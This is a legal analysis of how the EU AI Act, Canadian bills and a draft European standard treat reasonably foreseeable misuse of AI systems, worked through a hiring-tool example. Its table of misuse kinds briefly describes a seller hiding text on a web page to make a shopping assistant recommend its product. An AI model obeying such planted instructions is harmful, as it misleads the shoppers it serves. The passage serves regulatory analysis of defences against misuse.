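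The literal reading also has an odd effect after release. Because point (d) omits point (c) too, a developer that discovered a harmful misuse in its monitoring data would have to evaluate it but would not have to address it.

The residual-risk clause no longer mentions misuse, but it still requires the system's overall residual risk to be acceptable. A developer can hardly judge that honestly if it leaves out a danger it has just estimated as serious. Article 13 describes the risks of foreseeable misuse as risks "referred to in Article 9(2)", again without limiting the reference to point (a).

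Recital 65 is the clearest evidence that developers have a duty to mitigate misuse. Recitals explain an EU law and cannot override its articles, but courts use them to choose between possible readings. The European Commission's copy of Recital 65 calls for measures to mitigate foreseeable risks, in light of both the system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. It adds that addressing misuse should not require the developer to give the system specific additional training, though it encourages such training where necessary and appropriate. That exemption would be pointless if developers had no duty to mitigate misuse.

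The broad reading, that developers must act on foreseeable misuse as well as estimate it, is therefore stronger. In its non-binding guide, AESIA says Article 9 aims to mitigate risks in both intended and reasonably foreseeable uses. The academic article *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* likewise interprets the Act as requiring developers to anticipate foreseeable misuse and apply measures.

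The exemption for additional training is still a real concession. The developer of the promotion tool can block incomplete records without retraining, so the exemption matters little there. But for a system built on a language model, training the model to refuse certain requests is one of the main defences against misuse, and the recital makes that training optional.

Even on the narrow reading, a developer would have to warn deployers about foreseeable misuse and provide for human oversight. But it would not have to change the design, which is usually the most reliable measure. A developer facing a fine for leaving the design unchanged could fairly complain that the law was unclear. The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15 and could settle the question there in a sentence.

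### The new dates

Article 9 was due to apply to the uses in the annex, including recruitment, from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect six days before that date, delayed the requirements for those uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. For systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components, it delayed the requirements by a year, to August 2, 2028.

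The legislators gave their reasons for the delay in the recitals of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the version that Parliament adopted in June. Technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the system were all late, and applying the rules anyway would have raised the cost of compliance. That is a fair point about developers' costs, but the burden of the delay falls on the people these systems assess.

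The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028.

Systems already on the EU market when the high-risk rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their developers and deployers have until August 2, 2030 to comply. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model was placed there before the rules start to apply. A company that releases a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to new private employers for years without an Article 9 assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

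The exemption gives developers a reason to release early, and possibly to put off a redesign that would make an older system safer. Many AI products change too often to keep it for long, but the legislators could have set an end date for private systems too.

### The draft standard

Article 9 sets out what developers must achieve but gives little detail on how. The European standards bodies are supposed to supply the method. If the Commission cites their standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a developer who follows it complies with the requirements it covers.

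The standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, is still a draft. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC wrote it, and the two bodies submitted it to their national members for comment on May 7, 2026. The catalogue entry for their *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists February 12, 2025 as the due date for that stage and March 30, 2027 as the forecast publication date. If the publication date holds and the Commission cites the standard promptly, developers would have about eight months before the first deadline.

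The 71-page draft has a separate clause on foreseeable misuse in its chapter on identifying risks, a stage at which point (a) of Article 9 leaves misuse out. The drafters also describe the criteria for acceptable risk as covering both intended use and foreseeable misuse. If these parts remain in the final standard, a developer who follows it will have to address misuse whichever reading of Article 9 is correct.

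CEN and CENELEC have also changed the old product-safety definition of harm in Guide 51. They removed damage to property and the environment as harms in their own right and added interference with fundamental rights. Such interference counts as harm even if it causes no loss or the victim never notices it. One of their examples is covert surveillance, which can interfere with people's privacy.

This definition fits AI better than one based on injuries, but it makes risk harder to calculate. Engineers can count broken wrists, but they have no agreed unit for an interference with privacy, and some rights, described in the draft as absolute, permit no interference. An annex to the draft covers how to set criteria for such cases. The standard requires each developer to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the levels, so two developers could follow it correctly and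 accept different levels of risk.

### The ban on nudification systems

One EU rule on foreseeable misuse already applies. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, along with systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The press calls the first kind "nudification" apps. The ban is part of the Omnibus and also covers systems that are not high-risk.

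In the adopted text, the developer's purpose is enough for a breach but is not necessary. A developer who intends a system to make such material breaks the law by releasing it. A developer with no such intention also breaks the law if two conditions are met together:

- the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification;
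- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this result, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and that correct misuse which people observe or report.

A lack of safeguards therefore does not break the ban on its own. Suppose a company sells a photo editor to fashion retailers, and anyone can make it undress a person in a photograph by typing a simple request. The company cannot use its advertising as a defence. But if someone would have to rebuild the editor's model to produce such images, the company has not broken the ban, even if the editor has no filters.

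For deployers, the ban depends only on purpose. A retailer does not violate it by using the unsafe editor for ordinary catalogue photos, or by producing a prohibited image by accident. The drafters meant the ban to cover users such as an employee who uses the editor to undress a colleague in a photograph.

The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This is softer than the article itself, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. Some softening was probably unavoidable because no filter is perfect, but the difference in wording leaves considerable room for legal dispute.

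Developers must also expect users to try to get around the safeguards. Their duty to respond to a successful workaround depends partly on how they released the system. A company that runs its model through a website can watch for abuse and repair the safeguards. It has far less control over a model that people have downloaded, and under the recitals, open-source release is a factor in deciding which corrective measures are reasonable.

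A developer who tests whether a system will produce child sexual abuse material may produce some in the process. The drafters therefore included an exception for cases in which national law provides a defence, and the recitals mention red teaming and evaluation as examples.

The ban ties foreseeable misuse to safeguards far more clearly than Article 9 does. This difference is poor evidence of what legislators meant in 2024, because they wrote the ban two years later and for a single kind of abuse. It therefore gives little support to the narrow reading of Article 9, whose supporters could argue that legislators write such a duty clearly when they want one. The ban more immediately affects developers of image generators, who must work out what users will be able to make a system do before they can know whether they may release it in the EU.

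### The EU and Canadian choices compared

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, resembles both models. It shares Canada's term "high-impact", which it applies to AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed fields, including hiring and loan decisions. Businesses must check in advance whether their system is high-impact, and those that offer such systems must have a risk management plan and human oversight.

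The table sets the AI Act beside Canada's two bills, C-27 (with the 2023 amendments) and C-34.

| Drafting choice | EU AI Act | Canadian bills |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; Article 9 applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | C-27 lapsed in January 2025; C-34 is before Parliament |
| What triggers the duty | A regulated product or safety component, or an intended use on the Act's list | C-27: an intended use in one of seven classes, or a general-purpose design. C-34: user numbers or designation |
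| Wording for unplanned use | "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" | C-27: any other "reasonably foreseeable" use. C-34: none |
| Must the developer act on it? | Probably, although point (d) refers only to risks from intended use | C-27: yes, through measures against the resulting risks |
| Harms covered | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | C-27: physical and psychological harm, property damage, economic loss and biased output. C-34: a closed list of content and behaviour |
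| Limit on the risks | Only those that design or technical information can reasonably reduce | C-27: only those from intended or foreseeable uses |
| Result required | Acceptable residual risk, for each hazard and overall | C-27: measures that the developer has tested. C-34: "adequate" measures |
| Assessment after release | Continuous | C-27: again after certain updates. C-34: through digital safety plans |
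| Fake intimate images | No release if they are the purpose, or if they are foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | C-34: chatbot operators must take adequate measures, with no assessment before launch |

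## Which misuses count as reasonably foreseeable

Bill C-27, the Canadian code and the EU AI Act all limit the developer's search to what it could reasonably foresee. The Canadian code uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" without defining it. Article 3 of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may arise from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", including other AI systems.

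This definition is partly circular, since it explains foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behaviour. Recital 65 helps a little. According to the European Commission's copy, developers should cover uses they can reasonably expect to result from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the particular system's characteristics and use.

Together the two texts give a developer four questions to ask about any use it can think of:

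1. Is the use outside the intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use that the developer has described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents?
2. Could people's behaviour, or another system, bring it about?
3. Is that behaviour or interaction readily predictable?
4. Is it predictable for this system in particular, given what it does and who uses it?

Suppose a developer sells hobbyists an app that identifies wild mushrooms from photographs so they can learn the names. The instructions warn users not to rely on the app when deciding what to eat, but some will do so anyway. That use is outside the intended purpose, unless the advertising promotes the app for finding edible mushrooms. It results from human behaviour alone, without interaction with another system. Anyone could predict it, especially if the app puts a green tick beside edible species. The AI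 Act would not normally treat such an app as high-risk, so Article 9 would not apply to it, but the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse is the same for every system.

The AI Act's definition of misuse does not require harm. A tourist who orders dinner with a translation app built for hospitals is misusing it in the Act's sense, even though this is no cause for concern. CEN and CENELEC recognise a middle category, "other expected use", for uses that go beyond the instructions but that nobody would call misuse. The Act has no such category, so calling a use "misuse" there does not imply blame.

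Article 3 and the recital set slightly different thresholds. Article 3 covers uses that "may result" from predictable behaviour, whereas the recital refers to uses that the developer can reasonably expect. For example, a one-in-a-billion accident may happen, but few people would expect it. The recital supports the more practical reading, because no developer could look for everything that might happen.

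The grammar of Article 3 is also ambiguous. The words "reasonably foreseeable" could be read as applying to human behaviour alone, which would require developers to assess even interactions between systems that nobody could predict. That reading is very unlikely to be right, because the term being defined is foreseeable misuse.

### Seven kinds of misuse

| Kind | Example | What makes it predictable |
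|---|---|---|
| Careless use | A nurse enters a child's weight in pounds into a dosing tool that expects kilograms | People mix up units, especially late in a shift |
| Over-reliance | A driver reads messages while a driver-assistance feature steers | The feature works nearly every time, so drivers stop watching |
| Use on untested people or places | An emergency service transcribes calls with a speech-recognition tool whose developer never tested the local dialect | Nothing in the tool limits it to the tested dialects |
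| Drift to a new purpose | A city buys cameras to count cars, and the police start following individual drivers | The cameras already record number plates |
| Manipulation by third parties | A seller hides text on a web page that makes a shopping assistant recommend the seller's product | The seller can earn money this way at little risk |
| Deliberate abuse | A fraudster clones a young man's voice and asks his grandmother for money | Recordings are easy to find, and the fraud pays |
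| Unplanned interaction with other AI systems | A personal AI agent has a contract translated and signs it, though the translation tool's developer expected a person to check the result | The tool has a programming interface that agents can call |

Over-reliance is misuse even when the driver has switched on the right feature on the right kind of road, because the intended purpose includes the conditions of use. If the manual requires drivers to keep their eyes on the road, reading messages is outside that purpose.

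Drift also happens with ordinary products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), which cover consumer products, including apps and chatbots, mention building products designed for professionals that ended up in DIY shops. They also tell manufacturers to consider how their product and others may affect each other. For example, a software update might overwork a device's processor and overheat it.

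Manipulation by third parties fits the definition least well, because the seller who hides the text never uses the shopping assistant, and the shopper uses it exactly as the developer intended. The AI Act has a separate cybersecurity requirement that high-risk systems withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting their vulnerabilities, as quoted in *Position* (2025), a paper on making trained models forget data. The developer has to deal with the hidden text whether it classifies the problem as misuse or as cybersecurity.

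### Is deliberate abuse "misuse"?

AI researchers often use "misuse" to mean malicious use, as Schuett notes when he divides AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks. But product-safety specialists mostly use it to mean well-meaning people using a product the wrong way. CEN and CENELEC's *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* puts users who know they are acting unlawfully in a separate category called abuse.

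There are decent reasons for not counting deliberate abuse as reasonably foreseeable misuse. A ladder manufacturer can make a ladder safer for a painter in a hurry but can't stop a burglar from using it, and most people would blame the burglar for the break-in. Unlike a careless user, a malicious one also looks for a way around each safeguard.

The AI Act offers some support for this narrow reading. Its phrase "readily predictable human behaviour" comes from the product-safety tradition. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, published in In Compliance Magazine, finds it in a 2008 standard for machine tools, for example. A lawyer could argue that the EU's drafters adopted the tradition's limits as well as its wording.

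But Article 3 contains neither "lawful" nor "good faith", so anyone who wants to exclude abuse has to add words to it. The CEN and CENELEC paper is weak authority for reading those limits into a later law, because CEN and CENELEC wrote it for people who draft standards, explicitly offered no definitions in it, and made an exception for areas such as security.

The ban on nudification systems also favours the broad reading. It requires developers to account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and someone who uses such a system to make a nude image of a colleague is usually acting in bad faith. Article 3 defines that phrase for the whole Act. Although legislators added the ban two years later, it would be odd for the phrase to cover malicious users in one article and exclude them in another.

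Defenders of the narrow reading might cite the Act's other provisions on abuse, but these may leave gaps. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to assess and mitigate risks that include making bioweapons easier to develop. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model for designing proteins, falls into one such gap because of ambiguities in the Act and the Commission's narrow guidelines.

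According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), deployers' main duty concerning misuse is to take measures to keep use within the instructions. They do not have to anticipate new malicious uses of AI agents, such as someone hijacking one. If developers could ignore abuse as well, nobody would have to assess it for many systems.

### The test of a voice-cloning service

Suppose a company offers a service that clones a voice from a one-minute recording. It intends the service for audiobook narrators and patients who are losing their voices, and its terms allow customers to clone only their own voice. The AI Act would probably not class this service as high-risk, so the example tests the wording rather than the company's actual obligations.

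| Use | Product-safety reading | AI Act wording | Canadian code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A daughter clones her late father's voice for his funeral | Covered | Covered | Covered as inappropriate use, if it could harm someone |
| A student posts a joke recording of a local politician | Depends on whether the student knows it is unlawful | Covered | Covered |
| A fraudster imitates a grandson to ask for money | Not covered | Covered, if "human behaviour" includes crime | Covered as malicious use |

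The product-safety reading would require the company to consider the daughter but let it ignore the fraudster, who is at least as predictable and does far more damage. Whether the company had to consider the student would depend on what the student knew about the law. But all three upload a recording in the same way, so requiring the voice's owner to read out a random sentence first would obstruct all of them, unfortunately including the daughter.

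There is no such doubt under the Canadian code, because Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada specifically mentions the ability to "impersonate the voices of real people", which it says can enable deception on a scale that damages democratic and criminal justice systems. Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning, has signed the code and could hardly argue that fraud was outside its assessment. Under the code, developers of publicly available systems should also provide a free way to detect what their systems generate, though this would help investigators more than people receiving fraudulent calls.

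Abuse is also too common to leave out of an assessment. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and classified 3,828 of them (43%) under malicious actors and misuse. This may overstate the true share, because the databases depend on press coverage, which probably favors deepfake scams over dosing errors. But a developer that skipped the whole category would still be ignoring much of what is publicly known about how AI does harm.

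The broad reading is therefore the better rule for deciding which misuses to look for. The worries behind the narrow reading, that criminals adapt and that they deserve the blame, concern how much a developer must do about the misuses it finds. Legislators can address them by requiring reasonable safeguards, as the Canadian code does with its "proportionate measures".

### What makes a misuse foreseeable

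Developers of AI systems can use the same kinds of evidence as machinery manufacturers, such as past use and accidents, and a few other sources.

An earlier incident is the strongest evidence that a misuse is foreseeable, even if it involved another developer's product. Once fraudsters have used one voice-cloning service, other companies that offer voice cloning cannot call such fraud unforeseeable. A lack of recorded incidents is much weaker evidence that a misuse is unforeseeable, because incident databases omit whatever the press does not report. Their entries can also lack detail. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named developer or deployer for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use and misuse. A new developer could learn from such an entry that voice fraud happens, but not whose service the fraudster used.

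Published research can show that a misuse is possible before anyone has tried it. It is weaker evidence of what people will do, since an attack that takes a specialist a month in a laboratory is less predictable than one anybody can copy from a forum. The developer's own tests count for more because they concern the actual product. If its testers clone a stranger's voice in an afternoon, the developer has actually foreseen that misuse.

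Users sometimes reveal a misuse in advance through the questions they ask. If several police forces ask the manufacturer of a car-counting camera how long it can store number plates, the manufacturer can foresee that police may use the camera to record which cars pass, not just how many.

Even without any record of a misuse, a developer can consider how easy it would be and why someone would attempt it. Voice fraud, for example, was predictable without a precedent once a short recording from social media was enough to imitate someone. Sometimes the developer's own design tempts people to misuse the product. The European Commission tells manufacturers to consider whether children will be drawn to a product that is not meant for them, such as a battery or a detergent decorated with cartoon characters. Children might likewise be drawn to a chatbot for adults that has a cartoon face.

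US securities law also requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks they foresee. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with these disclosures. Tesla had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 93% of its cases. It had warned of accidents with its driver-assistance features before most of them happened, so it could hardly claim that they were a surprise. General warnings are weaker evidence of foresight, and almost half of the valid matches between filings and incidents rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

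### Whose foresight, and how exact?

The words "reasonably" and "readily" suggest a standard based on what a competent developer would have known, as does Schuett's test of reasonable effort. If only a developer's actual knowledge counted, its safest legal strategy would be never to test anything. According to In Compliance Magazine, a Louisiana statute likewise covers any use that the manufacturer should reasonably expect of ordinary persons in similar circumstances, though it is less clear whether fraudsters count as ordinary persons.

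What a competent developer would foresee should be only the minimum, though. A company that learns of an unusual danger from its own tests or a customer's letter cannot ignore it just because its competitors would not have known about it. Expectations also depend partly on a company's size. A start-up with three employees has no excuse for missing what a quick search of an incident database would show, but few people would expect it to run a large laboratory's research programme. If the possible harm is catastrophic, even the start-up needs to do much more, since under Schuett's rule the required effort grows with the possible damage. Foreseeability depends on the knowledge available before release, although courts judge it afterwards, when the harm looks obvious.

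A developer should not have to predict exactly how a harm will unfold. In an English case described by the law firm Mills & Reeve, a horse stumbled after a hurdle and hit a barrier, injuring the jockey. The trial judge dismissed his claim because nobody would have expected that event in those circumstances. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *PUWER regulations and "reasonably foreseeable"* (2013), the Court of Appeal held that the usual common-law test of foreseeability did not apply to the work-equipment rules involved.

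Requiring an assessment to foresee the exact course of an accident would make little sense before release, because the assessment cannot include details of something that has not happened. Allmendinger and colleagues make the same point about warnings to investors, which can describe only the kind of harm.

But the answer depends on how broadly a "kind of harm" is defined. When the researchers sorted harms into 24 types, half of the 1,901 incidents belonged to a type that the company had disclosed neither before nor after. The share fell to 42% when they used seven broad domains, and to 26% when they accepted any disclosed AI harm as a match. It fell only because the categories were broader, so the lower figures don't show that the companies had foreseen more.

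A description of a misuse is detailed enough if it lets the developer choose a safeguard. "People may deceive each other" is too broad, but "a caller uses a recording from the internet to imitate a relative and ask for money" is specific enough, even without naming the relative or the bank. If one safeguard would stop two versions of a misuse, the developer has little need to predict both.

### If everything is foreseeable

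Deciding which misuses of a general tool are reasonably foreseeable can seem pointless. A chatbot can help write almost anything, and if enough people use it, somebody will try nearly every misuse its developer can think of. Every misuse would then be foreseeable, the word "reasonably" would exclude nothing, and the developer would never know when it could stop looking. In its consumer-safety guidelines, the European Commission makes the problem worse by telling businesses to foresee dangers "as far as possible".

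One court tried to limit reasonable foreseeability by saying that it "does not encompass the far reaches of pessimistic imagination". In Compliance Magazine, which quotes the statement, says it is of little help to manufacturers because a jury decides what was foreseeable only after something has happened.

The limit excludes the odder misuses. Somebody could use a chatbot's limericks to send coded messages to a burglar, but a text message would be easier, and a developer has no reason to expect it. Recital 65 also ties predictability to the particular system, so the developer of a text-only chatbot does not have to assess voice cloning.

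However, this removes strange details more than whole kinds of misuse. For a general chatbot, fraud, harassment, malicious code and bad medical advice are all readily predictable, and no competent developer could leave any of them out. The objection is right about that, but the search can still be finite. The MIT AI Risk Repository, the classification that Allmendinger and colleagues used, condenses 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks into 24 types. A developer can work through 24 types, even if it can never list every way each might occur.

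How much to do about each type of misuse is a question of proportion. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Fabian Teichmann connects foreseeable misuse with the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a developer reduces a risk until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. Schuett's rule applies a similar idea to the search for misuses. The developer of a general chatbot might spend a day investigating its use for plagiarised school essays and many months investigating its use for biological weapons.

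Matching the effort spent on a misuse to how bad it could be is the best of the replies, because it gives the developer a reason to stop. But the developer needs some idea of how bad each misuse could be before it can set the effort, so it has to look quickly at everything before deciding where to look closely. People will also disagree about what is proportionate, particularly for harms to privacy or dignity.

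Schuett also defends the limit to foreseeable misuse on the grounds that it ensures developers answer only for risks they can control. This is less convincing for general tools, because the misuses a developer can foresee are often not the ones it can control. A developer can foresee that someone will paste a chatbot's polite letter into a fraudulent email, but it can do little to prevent this. It can, however, close an account over a misuse that nobody predicted. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can therefore excuse little with this argument. A company that releases its model for download has more reason to search thoroughly for misuses before release, because it can repair little afterwards.

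## Stating the system's purpose and who must assess it

Misuse is use outside the intended purpose, so a developer has to write down that purpose before it can look for misuse. This statement should cover the task, the users, the people affected, the setting, the uses the developer rules out, and what the developer assumes about human review.

The example from here on is an invented language-model tool that ranks job applicants, and its figures are also invented. In a year, 200 employers use it on 1,000,000 applications, or 5,000 each. Its developer pays for access to a language model that another company trained. Some of the employers are in the EU, so the AI Act applies.

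| Part of the statement | The hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the applications for one advertised job in order of how well they match the employer's written criteria |
| Users | Recruiters whom the employer has trained to use the tool |
| People affected | Everyone who applies |
| Setting | Ordinary recruitment, in languages the developer has tested |
| Excluded uses | Automatic rejection; decisions about promotion, pay or layoffs; ranking people who have not applied |
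| Human review | A recruiter reads every application and may depart from the order |

People writing such a statement can easily forget applicants because applicants neither buy nor use the tool, though they bear most of the harm if it goes wrong.

The assumption about human review matters most and is also the most likely to be false. If reading an application takes six minutes, reading 5,000 a year takes 500 hours, roughly a quarter of a full-time job. An employer that bought the tool to save time may not set those hours aside. The developer should therefore word the assumption so that somebody can check it. Somebody can use logs to check whether a recruiter opened every application before the employer rejected anyone, but not whether oversight was "appropriate".

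### Why a narrow statement does not shrink the duty

Describing the purpose narrowly doesn't reduce the harms a developer has to assess, because its search must cover both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A predictable use left out of the stated purpose still counts as foreseeable misuse. Suppose employers predictably read only the top 20 applications for each job. This is misuse if the developer states the purpose on the assumption that a recruiter reads them all, and ordinary use if the developer drops that assumption. Either way, the applicant in 21st place loses the same chance, and the developer has to assess that harm.

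The wording of the stated purpose does affect what happens after the search for risks. On the narrow reading of Article 9, developers must act only on the risks of intended use, so leaving a use out of the stated purpose would let them avoid some safeguards. This is the weaker reading, but it gives developers a reason to define the purpose narrowly.

A narrow statement of purpose can also shift work to customers. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that developers can choose how broadly to define what they assess before release. That choice helps determine who must reassess the system when someone later changes it.

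The bigger temptation is to describe a product as if hiring were not one of its purposes, to keep it out of the high-risk category altogether.

### Advertising, terms of use and combined systems

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make that difficult. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how the Commission would apply it.

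The Commission looks at everything the developer publishes about a product, including contracts, usage policies, sales material and technical documents. If these present the product as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, a clause forbidding use in hiring is not enough if the developer's website shows recruiters using the product.

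This partly closes the Act's gap for uses that are foreseeable but not intended. A company that sells summarising software to every department of a business could no longer claim that it did not intend the software to summarise résumés. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) interprets the draft as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It warns that this presumption may be hard to avoid, because many developers of general tools advertise them for human resources and recruitment.

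Another firm's summary, Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), notes that foreseeable misuse is still not, in itself, part of the intended purpose. The two positions are only just compatible. A predictable high-risk use counts as misuse if the developer has clearly excluded it, and as intended if the developer markets the product broadly and excludes nothing. Article 3 defines the purpose by what the developer specifies, so a company could argue in court that it doesn't specify a use by failing to exclude it. The Commission's approach is still the sensible one, because otherwise developers could reduce their duties by advertising more vaguely.

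The hiring tool is high-risk in any case. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks applicants for recruiters, who can review and override its recommendations. That tool is high-risk because its rankings remain a primary input to the decision. Human review is necessary for compliance, but it does not change a ranking tool's classification. The developer must also classify the tool before release, without waiting to see how employers use it.

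Careless advertising could still make the statement of purpose inaccurate. If the provider promises in a brochure that recruiters will only need to read the top 20 applications, then reading only those becomes part of the intended purpose, even if the instructions require otherwise.

Developers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. Software that only converts résumés into a standard format may qualify for an exemption for preparatory tasks. But if it is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences decisions about individuals, the Commission assesses the whole system. The same applies to AI agents that work together, such as when one collects applications from an inbox, another ranks them and a third sends invitations. A calendar tool that books interviews after the recruiter has chosen whom to invite could probably be left out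 of the assessment, because it is separable and does not influence the choice.

Assessing the combination makes sense because an early error can affect every later stage. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides a recruitment system into five stages: extracting information from documents, converting it into numbers, scoring, shortlisting and the final human decision. If the extraction software skips the second column of a résumé, the scoring stage may mark the applicant down because the experience listed there is missing.

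### Dividing the work along the supply chain

No single organisation knows everything needed to assess the hiring tool. The Canadian code splits the work between developers and managers, but if the product is built on someone else's model, the model maker is also involved.

| Organisation | What it is best placed to assess | What it should tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How the model behaves across many tasks, and where it fails | The product developer: the model's abilities and limitations |
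| Product developer | How the complete tool ranks people, in intended use and foreseeable misuse | The employer: accuracy, limitations, foreseeable misuse and how to oversee the tool |
| Employer (deployer) | Whether recruiters read the applications and understand the ranking | The product developer: problems and unexpected uses |

The product developer has the main legal duty because it places the high-risk system on the market, but it depends on the model maker for some of the evidence. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, makers of general-purpose models must give product developers documentation that lets them understand the model and comply with the Act, though makers can protect their trade secrets. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary EU code for these makers, commits signatories to answer necessary follow-up questions within 14 days, except in exceptional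 circumstances.

The hiring tool's developer might ask the model's maker whether the model scores the same résumé differently under another name, and how much notice customers get before a new version replaces the old one. If the maker has never tested the effect of names, the developer needs to know, because it will have to run the test itself.

Punzi and colleagues, who worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, warn that when information is missing, the product developer lacks evidence that its tool complies, the employer struggles to oversee it, and the applicant bears the consequences. They analysed the rules and a model recruitment system, so their work does not show how often makers withhold information that developers need.

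Makers of open-source models do not have to give product developers the Article 53 documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. But Article 25 still seems to require a written agreement on information and technical help between such a maker and anyone who builds a high-risk system on its model. It is hard to see how a maker could arrange this when thousands of strangers have downloaded the model.

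Developers also need information from employers. Suppose half the applicants are women, and employers shortlist 10% of the men but 9% of the women. At one employer that is 250 men and 225 women a year, and chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one year in four. Across all 200 employers it is 50,000 men and 45,000 women, a gap too large to be due to chance. Only the developer could discover the overall gap, and only if its contracts require employers to share their results.

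### When an employer takes on the developer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which an employer, or anyone else, can become the developer of a high-risk system in the eyes of the law:

- putting its own name or trademark on the system, though a contract may allocate the duties differently;
- substantially modifying the system;
- changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

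A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee or plan for it and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose that the developer assessed. Schnurr tests these rules on several hiring cases, which carry over to the invented tool.

| Change | Who has the developer's duties? |
|---|---|
| An employer adds performance reviews and video analysis, then ranks staff for promotion | Probably the employer |
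| An employer uses a tool assessed for entry-level jobs to fill all its jobs | Unclear |
| An employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the tool's settings | Unclear; it depends partly on which settings the developer assessed |
| The developer switches to a newer language model | The developer, which may have to assess the tool again |
| A company builds its own ranking tool on a general assistant | That company |
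| Recruiters use a general assistant to compare résumés while ranking applicants themselves | Unclear |

The hiring tool's developer can settle some of these cases in advance. If it tests every cut-off the settings allow, the original assessment will still apply when an employer moves the cut-off. This takes more work before release, but few of the 200 employers would have the staff to carry out a developer's assessment.

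An employer whose recruiters stop reading the applications probably remains a deployer. It is ignoring the instructions, but it has not obviously modified the tool.

When somebody else takes over the duties, the original developer is no longer responsible as the developer of that particular system, but it must still help the new one. Since the July 2026 amendments, Article 25 has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A developer is exempt from helping if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The hiring tool's developer cannot use this exemption because its product is already high-risk, but the maker of a general assistant could.

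Schnurr finds it unclear whether such a maker would still have to help under the separate rule on written agreements, which has no such exemption. The Act also does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original developer. The developer of the hiring tool should therefore ask for notice of changes in its contracts, or it may first learn of a change from a complaint.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

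A general-purpose model has no single purpose against which to measure misuse. Its maker can still state which tasks it has tested and which it advises against, but it can't list every possible use. The AI Act therefore regulates these models by their capabilities.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, treats companies that fine-tune (further train) somebody else's model as a separate group in the chain. Such a company can become the maker of a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold for this of one third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, far more than a hiring-software company would normally use for fine-tuning.

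The makers of the most capable models have extra duties under Article 55. These concern systemic risk, which the Act ties to a model's "high-impact capabilities". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy, such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the duties:

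- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- monitor, report and address serious incidents;
- maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The Code of Practice turns the second of these into a procedure. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part, signatories commit to four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks, with a scenario for each.
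2. Analyse each risk, for example with uplift tests, which measure how much more people can do with the model than with the tools they already had.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria set out in the company's safety framework.
4. If they are not, add safety or security measures and start again from the first step.

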